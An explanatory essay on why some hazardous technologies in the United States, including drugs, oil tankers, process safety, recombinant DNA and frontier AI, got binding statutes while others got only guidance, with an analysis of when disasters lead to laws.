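# Why Some Hazardous Technologies Got Binding Laws and Others Only Guidance

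## What makes a safety rule binding

The United States regulates different hazardous technologies in very different ways. A refinery that processes large amounts of flammable gas must follow a detailed federal rule on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Congress ordered a federal agency to write that rule. A university laboratory that alters a virus follows guidelines for most of its biosafety, which means preventing accidental infection or release in biological work. Those guidelines bind the laboratory because it takes federal research money. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are covered by a handful of state laws and by a one-page set of promises that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

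The size of the danger only partly explains why some hazardous technologies got binding laws and others only guidance. Disasters push lawmakers to act, though many do not lead to a law. It also matters whether an agency already has power over the hazard, who in the industry would gain from a law, whether firms acted first by setting up their own programme, and whether states and cities have started to legislate. These explanations depend on what counts as binding, which needs to be defined first because several arrangements lie between plain advice and an act of Congress, and some of them have more force than the law does.

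### From advice to statute

Guidance is official or expert advice that people can ignore without penalty, unless something else, such as a grant condition, makes it binding. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety rules, answers questions about its requirements by letter. In one letter, it told a boilermakers' union that such letters "cannot create additional employer obligations" (OSHA, 2003). Agencies like guidance because it is quick. They can issue or withdraw it without the public notice and comment that a binding rule normally needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021).

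Calling a document guidance does not always make it nonbinding. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance on air monitoring, despite the usual disclaimer that it bound nobody, because state authorities had to change companies' permits to satisfy it. The same court refused to review EPA guidance on mining permits because state permit authorities were free to ignore it.

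A voluntary programme is a set of safety commitments that firms adopt without legal compulsion, alone or through a trade body or an accord with government. It applies only to the firms that join and depends on them keeping their word. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a purely voluntary example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. It commits each company to four levels of checks on its models, among them reviews by evaluators from outside the company and supervision by an independent committee of its board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), so a signatory that broke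 its promise would risk little beyond embarrassment.

Private bodies of engineers and companies write industry standards. Coglianese (2022) points out in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* that these standards often take the same form as legal rules. One fire code, for example, provides that "no open-flame producing devices" shall be allowed inside a crop maze. The body that wrote the code cannot fine anyone, and the maze's owner has no legal duty to obey it until a legislature or agency adopts it or a contract requires compliance.

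A funding condition is the first of these rules to carry a penalty, but it binds only those who take the funder's money. The best-known example in biology is a set of guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA and RNA that scientists have joined together or made. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an organisation that receives NIH support for such work must apply the guidelines to all its projects of this kind, including those that others fund. NIH enforces the condition itself. It can suspend or end the award, or require the organisation to get its approval in advance for any or all such projects. Under NIH's *Remedies for Noncompliance or Enforcement Actions*, it can also withhold payments and disallow costs. A company that takes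 no NIH money can lawfully ignore the guidelines.

Funding rules can also impose an outright ban. In July 2026 the federal government prohibited federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly, experiments that could give a biological agent harmful new properties with serious consequences for society. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) traces the policy to an executive order. Congress passed no new statute to create the prohibition, which applies through funding.

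A legislature can also impose a general duty of care, a broad legal obligation to be safe that doesn't list the precautions and applies even to people who have accepted no funding. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized" hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA enforces this clause only where no specific standard covers the hazard. It must prove that the employer exposed workers to such a hazard and that a feasible and useful remedy existed. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* notes that OSHA has used the clause to police combustible dust, the fine sugar, wood or metal powder that can explode when it hangs in the air.

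The fines are modest. Gilmore (2026), in *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*, a memorandum from the acting head of OSHA's enforcement directorate, gives a ceiling of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. Discounts for small size, among other things, can bring a serious violation down to $1,085. (The figures are last year's. A government shutdown left the statisticians without the October 2025 price index that the yearly adjustment depends on.)

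The larger problem with the general duty clause is proving a violation. OSHA issues fewer than 1,000 citations a year under the clause and more than 61,000 under its specific standards, according to an undated count in *A Guide to OSHA's General Duty Clause*, published by LHSFNA, a construction labourers' health and safety fund. The guide attributes the gap partly to the clause's vagueness. The criminal penalty for a worker's death also omits the general duty. Under OSHA's *SEC. 17. Penalties*, an employer whose wilful violation kills a worker can go to prison for up to six months, but only if the employer broke a standard, rule, order or regulation. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, by contrast, puts general duties at the centre and makes a breach of them a crime, whether or not anybody dies.

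A rule is a requirement that an agency writes under power given to it by a statute, and it legally binds everyone within its scope. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and defend the final text in court if somebody sues. OSHA's lockout rule of 1989, for instance, requires employers to cut off and secure the power to a machine before anyone services it. The maximum fines are the same as under the general duty, but OSHA doesn't have to prove that the hazard was recognised, because the rule already specifies the hazard and the remedy.

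Sometimes the legislature requires an agency to issue a safety rule. In *Section 304 of the Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990), Congress gave the Secretary of Labor 12 months to issue a chemical process safety standard and listed 14 things the standard had to require of employers "at minimum". They include a written assessment of workplace hazards, training for contractors, procedures for managing changes to equipment, and an investigation of every incident that caused or could have caused a major accident. If the agency stalls, outsiders can ask a court to compel it to write the rule. Once the rule is in force, employers who break it face the usual OSHA penalties.

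Congress can also write a duty into the statute itself instead of leaving it to an agency. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new oil tankers in American waters to have double hulls and set a timetable for retiring older single-hulled ships. Shipowners had no rulemaking to wait for or contest. The Coast Guard enforces the requirement and can seek fines or keep a ship out of port.

The effort needed to undo a requirement rises more reliably along this scale than the severity of the penalty. A university that loses its NIH awards for recombinant work can lose far more than a chemical plant that pays $16,550 for a serious breach of a rule Congress ordered. President Biden revoked President Trump's 2019 order restricting how agencies use guidance on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, but repealing a rule generally takes another round of notice and comment, and repealing a statute takes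 an act of Congress.

### How advice comes to bind without a new statute

Grant terms are the most direct way to make a safety rule binding, and a funder can widen them on its own authority. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including disease-causing microbes that no one has modified. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would apply to any institution that receives any NIH funding, whereas the current guidelines apply only to institutions with NIH support for recombinant or synthetic work. Everyone else would be "encouraged" to follow it. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

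Contracts can make a safety standard binding between private parties. A plant owner can write an engineering standard into an agreement with a builder, who then owes damages for departing from it. Insurers can also make compliance with a standard a condition of coverage. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own inspectors to the boilers it insured, decades before most American states had boiler laws. In both cases, a business with money at stake enforces the standard, either by suing or by ending the policy.

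After an injury, the injured person can bring a negligence suit, asking a court to find that the defendant took less care than the law expects. Coglianese notes that lawyers use voluntary standards to establish how much care was required. Following industry custom is not always a defense. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, although no statute required radios and most of the industry had not adopted them.

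Courts can get ahead of both legislators and industry, but they do so unpredictably and one case at a time. AI companies already face this uncertainty. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in 2026 of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the suit relies partly on a California computer-crime law that is much older than the technology.

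OSHA uses private standards in a similar way. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* cites a spokesperson as saying that the agency cannot enforce an industry standard as such, but can use one to show that the industry recognised a hazard. A standard that employers were free to ignore can therefore help prove one of the four elements of a General Duty Clause violation against them.

The last route turns the private text into law. In adoption by reference, which American lawyers call incorporation by reference, an agency issues a rule that identifies a document published elsewhere and makes it binding without reprinting it. As of January 2018, federal regulations had done this with private standards more than 17,000 times, according to *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law* (Bremer, 2022). The agency doesn't have to write the technical requirements itself, and it gets ones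 that many firms already follow.

When an agency adopts a private standard into its rules, people may have to pay to read the law, because private bodies usually hold the copyright and depend on income from sales. Bremer found that about a third of the standards adopted in federal pipeline safety rules were not free online, and that a full set cost $9,477.85. The agency also has to name a particular edition. When the private body revises its standard, the old edition stays law until the agency amends its rule.

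### Whether the legislature acted, and whether anyone is bound

Whether a statute covers a hazard is a separate question from whether the safety rules for it are binding. A statute can leave safety measures voluntary, and rules outside a statute can be binding.

An agency can issue a strong rule without a new statute. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the Interior Department tightened its requirements for offshore wells under powers it had held for decades. Every agency rule needs authority from a statute, but that statute may be much older than the concern that prompted the rule.

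Legislatures can also pass laws that bind almost nobody. A 2016 aviation statute directed the Federal Aviation Administration to publish nonbinding guidance on using drones in emergencies. Other statutes require little more than disclosure. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires plants to report their toxic releases to the public, and a plant that accurately reports a large release has met that duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but leaves most of the frameworks' content to the developers.

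A laboratory's ordinary recombinant work falls under the NIH guidelines, but if the same laboratory keeps anthrax, it must also follow binding federal regulations on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. NIH's *Public Health Security* links these regulations to a 2002 statute against bioterrorism, as part of biosecurity, meaning the prevention of theft and deliberate misuse.

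The table gives the main outcome for twelve hazards. Where no binding federal requirement followed, it gives the year of the voluntary step or the abandoned attempt.

| Hazard | Outcome | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Statute: makers must show safety before sale | 1938 |
| Oil spills | Statute that sets duties itself | 1990 |
| Process safety | Rule that Congress ordered in 1990 | 1992 |
| Combustible dust | No general federal rule; OSHA dropped its attempt | 2017 |
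| Offshore drilling | Rules under an existing statute | 2010 |
| Recombinant DNA | Guidelines that bind through funding | 1976 |
| Dangerous pathogens | Statute that ordered rules | 2002 |
| Nuclear power | Statute: private reactors need a federal licence | 1954 |
| Aviation | Statute: federal licensing of pilots and aircraft | 1926 |
| Nanomaterials | Voluntary programme, then a reporting rule | 2008, 2017 |
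| Boilers | State laws, later built on a private code | From 1907 |
| Frontier AI | Voluntary accord and state laws; no federal statute | 2026 |

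## How a disaster becomes a law, and why many do not

Several of the statutes in that table came soon after a disaster. Congress passed the drug law of 1938 months after a medicine killed about a hundred people, and the oil spill law of 1990 the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. But it passed no new safety statute after sugar dust blew up a refinery in Georgia in 2008 or after an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, though both accidents killed workers and led the national news.

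The usual account of how disasters lead to laws cannot explain why only some of them do. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, describe as commonplace among scholars the claim that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. On this account, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and elected officials regulate. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation that suits them. The tragedy account relies on hindsight. Once a law exists, somebody can nearly always find a tragedy that came before it, but few people could have said at the time of the disaster whether a law would follow.

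### From the harm to the vote

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a more useful account in 1984, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises as three streams of activity. The problem stream holds the troubles that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists keep redrafting whether or not anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what officials think the public mood is. Occasionally someone joins a problem to a ready proposal while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called these brief moments windows.

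A disaster affects the problem stream. Statistics about a hazard can pile up for years without prompting anyone to act, and Kingdon thought that problems usually need "a little push". The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the events that can provide this push precisely enough to measure them. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or shows that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. That last condition matters because industries and agencies normally know about a hazard long before anyone else and have time to prepare their case. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will hold attention.

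DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, although it had killed over two million people by early 2021. Experts had expected a pandemic, and the disease spread over months and struck everywhere. It still took up a great deal of Congress's time, but they found little sign that policymakers had learned lessons they could apply to the next pandemic.

After a sudden harm, news coverage comes first. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007), a study of five disasters, estimated that the *New York Times* ran 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills in 1989–91 than the amount of oil spilled would predict. Public opinion can shift within weeks. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The share of Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants fell from 57% a month before the accident to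 46% a month after.

Hearings follow a disaster because they are easy to hold and don't commit anyone to act. Kahn counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings during the 1979–80 Congress, but only three during the 1987–88 Congress.

Then someone has to supply the text of a law. A bill already drafted and debated before the disaster saves months or years, and its sponsors know which clauses opponents will fight and what they might accept instead. Meanwhile, the companies involved have to decide whether to resist a law or settle for one they can tolerate.

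Supporters of a new law have limited time after a disaster. Three years after the disasters in Kahn's study, the *Times* had stopped covering them. A bill also dies if it has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress, and its sponsors must start again. Even a bill that passes may not change much. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing programmes, without any check on whether those programmes work.

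### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

Public attention leads to law far more readily for some hazards than for others. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared four hazards and found that the politics of each differed. Oil spills do damage that anyone can see on television, and public outrage over the Exxon Valdez broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. The Three Mile Island accident did little visible damage. It killed no one and released very little radioactivity, and it happened when politicians had already taken sides on nuclear power. Opponents could call it a near catastrophe and supporters could answer that the containment had held, so few people on either side had to change their minds.

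The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes is odder, because both damage buildings in much the same way. California passed a law on school construction in 1933, the year of the Long Beach earthquake. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led within two years to state laws on building near faults and on hospital safety. The federal government has had an earthquake programme since 1977 but created one for windstorms, modelled on it, only in 2004. In the lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) could name only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much as the Californian earthquakes.

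Birkland gave several reasons. People dread earthquakes more because they come without warning, while a hurricane forecast lets people prepare or leave. Big earthquakes have struck California repeatedly, so officials there could build on what they learned from the last one. Reducing earthquake damage mostly takes engineering, while reducing hurricane damage often requires unpopular limits on where people may build. Earthquakes also had a large professional lobby, and hurricanes had no comparable one. Scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, while San Francisco's boosters were playing down the earthquake that had just destroyed the city, and by the 1970s seismologists and structural engineers were pressing for a national programme.

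The two hazards differ on all of these points at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them explains the different outcomes. The professional community is the factor most likely to apply to technology as well, because it keeps proposals alive between disasters, as Kingdon's policy stream requires.

### Bills that were waiting

The drug law of 1938 is the usual textbook example of a law produced by a tragedy. Under the previous law, of 1906, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines, but nobody had to test a drug before selling it. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced a replacement on 12 June 1933. Cavers, one of the law professors who helped draft the bill, describes what happened next in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

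Three disputes delayed the bill. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a suspect product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, did not want to share the job with the FDA. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted courts to be able to reconsider the government's limits on poisons in food. The press mostly ignored the bill. In five years the *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. By June 1936 both chambers had passed versions of the bill, but the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise on advertising and the bill failed. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House delayed it.

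In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company's pharmacist had checked the mixture for appearance, flavour and fragrance. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 71 adults and 34 children died. FDA staff tracked down almost all of the remaining stock, but their only legal ground for removing it was that it was sold as an "elixir", which has to contain alcohol, and it contained none.

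Accounts differ on how much the deaths helped the bill pass. FDA's own history, *Part II*, says the public outcry propelled it through Congress. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) says the parties had settled most of their arguments by 1937 but Congress had stalled, and the deaths hastened the bill's passage. Cavers gives the deaths even less credit for the timing, writing that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. But he does credit them with the requirement for a safety check before sale. No earlier version of the bill had included one, and Cavers thought the poisoning could well have happened even if Congress had already enacted one of those versions. After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman wrote bills to keep a new drug off the market until the government had looked at the evidence for its safety, and Congress added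 Chapman's text to the main bill.

Events in the following months support Cavers, because the deaths did not end the opposition. In the spring of 1938 Congress put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of policing drug advertising, and a House committee added a right to challenge the FDA's rules in court that was so broad that the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law. House and Senate negotiators softened that clause in June, and President Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938. The deaths probably did bring the law forward, since Cavers called himself a "biased judge" of the campaign and a bill that had failed for five years might well have failed again. There is stronger evidence that the deaths led Congress to include a check before sale.

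Thalidomide had a similar effect in 1962, though the law was less closely related to the harm. Doctors in Europe and Australia had prescribed the sedative to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities. The United States escaped most of this because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to clear the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, but it had grown out of hearings about high prices, and by June 1962 opponents had stripped out much of it. On 15 July the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story, and President Kennedy signed a drug law less than three months later.

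The 1962 law left out Kefauver's price controls. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time. The new law required the FDA to approve the drug first. Companies also had to prove that their drugs worked, although *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) argues that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the deformities, and that it has since led to deaths by keeping useful drugs off the market. The first claim is largely fair, since the older law had already given Kelsey the means to hold the drug back. The second claim is much broader and depends on how one counts medicines that nobody developed.

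A disaster can build support for a proposal that has little to do with what caused it. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that local emergency services coped well with the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet Congress moved the federal disaster agency into a new department focused on terrorism. The agency's work on limiting damage from natural disasters declined, and Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

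The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is a clearer example of a disaster leading to a law. Since 1975 the House and Senate had disagreed over who should pay for oil spills, up to what limit, and whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. Some of the bill's supporters had predicted that only a catastrophic spill would end the stalemate. On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The House passed a bill that November by 375 votes to 5. Negotiators took until the following summer to reconcile it with the Senate's version. Both chambers approved the result without a vote against, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. The earlier bills had mostly been about liability and compensation. Congress added the requirement for double hulls after the spill, much as it had added the safety check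 on drugs after the poisonings.

### How long it took

The table shows the number of whole months from the first national news of each disaster in the United States to the president's signature on a safety statute. The disasters in the first five rows each led to a statute.

| Disaster | News breaks | Statute signed | Months | Already under way, or what came instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Mid-October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | 8 | Bill pending since 1933 |
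| Thalidomide | 15 July 1962 | 10 October 1962 | 3 | Bill pending since 1961 |
| Bhopal gas leak | 3 December 1984 | 17 October 1986 | 22 | Renewal of the toxic waste law, already before Congress |
| Exxon Valdez | 24 March 1989 | 18 August 1990 | 17 | Successive bills since 1975 |
| Anthrax letters | 4 October 2001 | 12 June 2002 | 8 | No bill, but a 1996 law to build on |
| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979 | None | – | Stricter rules from the existing regulator |
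| Imperial Sugar | 7 February 2008 | None | – | A bill that passed only the House |
| Deepwater Horizon | 20 April 2010 | None | – | New rules under an old statute |
| West, Texas | 17 April 2013 | None | – | An executive order |

Some of these delays depend on the start and end dates chosen. The thalidomide delay is ten months instead of three if counted from November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug. The Bhopal row refers to the right-to-know law of 1986, but Congress did not order the process safety rule until November 1990, almost six years after the leak. "None" for Three Mile Island means that the accident led to no safety statute of its own, although in 1980 Congress did attach conditions on emergency planning to the law that funded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

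Each of the five statutes became law within two years of its disaster, while newspapers were still covering it. Four of the five had a bill or a renewal already in Congress, and the anthrax law extended an existing scheme. But having a bill ready did not guarantee success. When the Deepwater Horizon blew out in 2010, a bill on offshore drilling leases had been before the House since 2009. The House passed an expanded version in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it.

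Death toll does not separate the disasters that led to laws from those that did not. The grounding of the Exxon Valdez killed nobody and led to one of the strictest statutes on the list. An explosion of stored fertiliser in West, Texas, killed fifteen people and led to an executive order. In three of the four cases that produced no new law, an agency already had broad power over the hazard and could respond without Congress. The fourth, Imperial Sugar, partly fits this pattern because OSHA could have written a dust rule on its own authority.

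### The disasters that nobody cites

Five of the nine disasters in the table led to laws, but that high rate is misleading because of how the cases were chosen. The first five rows are included because their laws are famous, and the other four because they are famous failures to produce one.

Estimating how likely a disaster is to produce a law requires counting the disasters that didn't. If a hundred serious accidents happened over some decades and five led to statutes, a historian who started from the statutes would find a disaster behind every one and might conclude that disasters make laws, even though 95 accidents changed no statute. The real numbers may not be far from these invented ones. The US Chemical Safety Board has investigated well over a hundred industrial chemical accidents since it began work in 1998, and in that time Congress has passed no new general statute on process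 safety.

Case studies often start from laws that were passed. Matejova argues in *Silver Linings* that some disasters push institutions onto a new path, using the Torrey Canyon, Santa Barbara and Exxon Valdez oil spills as evidence. These spills help show how a spill can change institutions, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens because they are among the most consequential in recent history.

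Famous laws also had causes besides the disasters they are known for. DeLeo and colleagues report research suggesting that a single disaster seldom creates an opportunity to change policy by itself, and that policy tends to change after officials have seen the same failure several times. They also report that school shootings draw enormous attention but seldom change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Some safety laws have no disaster behind them. For example, no reactor accident prompted the nuclear licensing law of 1954. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, traces regulation after crises back to nineteenth-century mine accidents, railway accidents and cholera, but treats crises as only one type of trigger.

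### Kahn's test of the votes

Kahn's study avoids part of this problem by looking at how legislators voted, whether or not their side won. He chose five disasters: Three Mile Island; the Exxon Valdez; Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood beside a chemical dump where officials declared an emergency in 1978; Bhopal, where gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in India killed more than 2,000 people in 1984; and Chernobyl, where a Soviet reactor exploded in 1986. If disasters make legislators favour regulation, the same legislator should vote for it more often on bills connected with a recent disaster than on other environmental bills.

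The votes came from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that publishes a yearly scorecard of the votes it considers most important and says which side was the green one. Kahn used 380 votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002, and picked out fifteen that came after one of the five disasters and dealt with the same subject. His basic equation was

P(green vote) = member + year + B × (vote tied to a disaster) + ideology.

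The "member" term accounts for each representative's usual leanings, and the "year" term accounts for whatever made everyone's votes greener or less green in a particular year. The last term is a standard score of how liberal or conservative the member's whole voting record was in that Congress. B is the remaining gap between a member's votes on the disaster bills and the same member's votes on other environmental bills in the same year.

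B was negative. Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the green side on the bills tied to disasters. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, against a usual absence rate of 9.8%. One would expect this of members who disliked a bill and did not want to be seen opposing it.

Responses varied widely around the average, both between disasters and between members. Members were 15.1 points more likely to vote green on bills that followed Love Canal and 27 points less likely on those that followed Chernobyl. Northeastern representatives voted greener after both Love Canal and Bhopal, and liberal Northeasterners who took little corporate money were the most likely to do so. Kahn could match campaign finance records to about half the members. Those who took nothing from corporations were 5.7 points more likely to vote green after a disaster, and each extra ten points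 in the corporate share of a member's contributions lowered that figure by 7.5 points. In *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), the university's announcement of the study, Kahn said that disasters "polarize the Congress; they're not uniting Congress".

Kahn's explanation was that the bills had changed. After a disaster, committed environmentalists propose something bolder than usual, and moderates who would have backed an ordinary bill vote no. He tested this roughly, using the 225 votes for which the sponsor was known. Sponsors of the disaster bills took the pro-environment side 72.7% of the time over their careers, against 56.9% for sponsors of the others. When Kahn controlled for the sponsor's record, the drop in support over the years to 1998 shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

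So the headline result does not show that disasters make legislators less willing to regulate, and Kahn himself said that the shocks did not reduce regulation. A bolder bill with fewer supporters may still produce a stronger law than a modest one would have.

The choice of votes matters even more. The League's scorecard normally leaves out matters on which nearly everyone agrees. It therefore excluded the final vote on the oil spill bill, 375 to 5, but included four closer votes on amendments to it. On one of those, about when a negligent shipowner should lose the protection of the liability limits, the environmental side won 213 to 207. On a similar amendment the next day, it lost 185 to 197. The scorecard also left out the House's 350 to 10 vote, after Three Mile Island, for more money to train nuclear inspectors. Fourteen of the fifteen votes in the study were on amendments. These votes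 show where members disagreed on details, but they show little about whether Congress was willing to act.

Some of the fifteen votes were only loosely connected to the disaster. The three Chernobyl votes took place in July and August 1987, more than a year after the explosion, and two of them concerned a nuclear liability law that Congress would have had to deal with anyway because it was due to expire on 1 August. Two of the three Love Canal votes came in September 1982, four years after the emergency and long after the news coverage had ended. The Bhopal result rests on a single vote, which created the public register of toxic releases by 212 to 211.

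The design also compares votes within the same year, so it would miss a disaster that made members more supportive of all environmental bills at once. It includes only bills that reached the floor, but getting a bill there may be the most important thing a disaster does. The oil spill bill had failed to become law for fourteen years, a history that Kahn's equation does not include.

Kahn also asked which disasters enlarged the government's role, and Love Canal stands apart. It led to Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste, on which the EPA had spent about $30 billion by 2000. The register of toxic releases that followed Bhopal cost $6.6 million to run in 2004, when the agency's budget was $8.37 billion. Kahn's explanation was that there were thousands of abandoned dumps with no owner to fine into behaving better, so the government had to do the work itself. Nuclear plants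 were few, and oil companies could respond to the threat of penalties. This is a sensible reading of the five cases, but they are too few to settle the question.

### When concern does not become policy

Later studies have used more events, mostly natural disasters, and their findings conflict. *The Politics of Natural Disasters* (2020) covers 44 years of senators' votes on environmental bills. Senators became more supportive after disasters that killed unusually many people, but not after those that caused unusually large economic losses. The change was slow to appear and did not last. According to *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, which uses federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014, members of Congress from districts hit by a hurricane were more likely to support environmental regulation the following year. That change persisted, and the members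 who made it lost votes at the next election. Most of them held safe seats, had long experience or were already strongly pro-environment. The disaster seems to have let them do what they already favoured, which is close to Kahn's finding about Northeastern liberals.

Disasters can also draw attention away from Congress. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan studied the days when a natural disaster pushes politics out of the news. According to the American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025), members of Congress then become more likely to vote the way their special-interest donors want. An accident at a chemical plant would put the chemical industry in the headlines, but it could help every other industry with a bill on the floor that week.

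The most direct challenge to the idea of focusing events comes from Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters*, a working paper from the London School of Economics. They ask why disasters linked to the climate so often raise public concern without leading to laws that cut emissions. Their model gives a disaster two opposing effects. It frightens voters, who overreact to vivid events and demand action. It also destroys wealth, which makes any new spending more painful. In the simplest version of the model, a disaster reduces action on emissions whenever

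γδK > βακθψ.

On the left, δ is the severity of the damage, K is the capital exposed to it, and γ measures how much a loss of income hurts. On the right, β is how much politicians care about the future, α is how well emission cuts work, and κ is how strongly climate risk raises the chance of another disaster. The other two terms describe the alarm, with ψ for how far a disaster raises future risk and θ for how much voters overreact to it. Because severity appears only on the left, a worse disaster in the model is more likely to set policy back, even as the public grows more worried.

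They illustrate this with the storms that struck Western Europe in early 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more disasters that year than their own histories would predict, so the study compares them with their neighbours. Across the region, the countries that lost the largest share of national income had the largest rise in concern about global warming but added the fewest climate laws afterwards. Luxembourg lost about 3% of its national income, and the share of its people who were seriously concerned rose by about 30%, yet it was the only country that did not step up its lawmaking. Over the decade to 2000, the four badly hit countries had on average 0.3 fewer climate laws each than the rest.

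That is a small difference between small numbers from four small countries. Galanis and colleagues call the exercise an illustration, not a causal test. They do cite other work that is consistent with their result, including a study of European political parties in which only the Greens paid more attention to the environment after extreme weather, and only briefly. Their claim to contradict Birkland is slightly overstated, because he never said that the largest disasters would produce the most law.

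The model's main mechanism should also be weaker for hazardous technologies. Rebuilding after a great storm can strain a whole country's finances, while a safety rule for refineries or tankers costs the government little because the companies pay to comply. The storms also lacked an obvious culprit like Exxon. A secondary argument in the paper applies better to hazardous technologies. Galanis and colleagues suggest that a disaster puts officials into a crisis frame of mind, in which urgent recovery work crowds out slower legislation. After an industrial accident, the regulators who know enough to draft a better rule are often the same people investigating the accident.

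## Process safety: a regulator ordered by Congress to act

Congress responded to the Bhopal gas leak twice. In October 1986, 22 months after the leak, it required American plants to tell the public about the toxic chemicals they held and released. It did not order two federal agencies to make plants prevent such accidents until November 1990. OSHA could have written a process safety rule without that order at any point in the six years after the leak. The remaining questions are why Congress gave the order when it did and whether the order made any difference.

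### Two leaks at one company's plants

The Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal stored a large amount of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that heats up when it meets water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) lists the equipment that should have contained the leak. The plant had moved the tank's refrigeration to another area. The scrubber, which should have neutralised the gas, was not running. The flare tower, which should have burned off the rest, was out of service because of corrosion. The water curtain was too small for a leak of that size. More than 40 tons spread over the surrounding neighbourhood and reportedly killed close to 3,800 people immediately.

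After Bhopal, Union Carbide stopped production at its plant of similar design in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985, shortly after production restarted, a different pesticide ingredient leaked there and put about 100 people in hospital. Nobody died, but the leak made it much harder to argue that such accidents happened only in badly run plants in poor countries.

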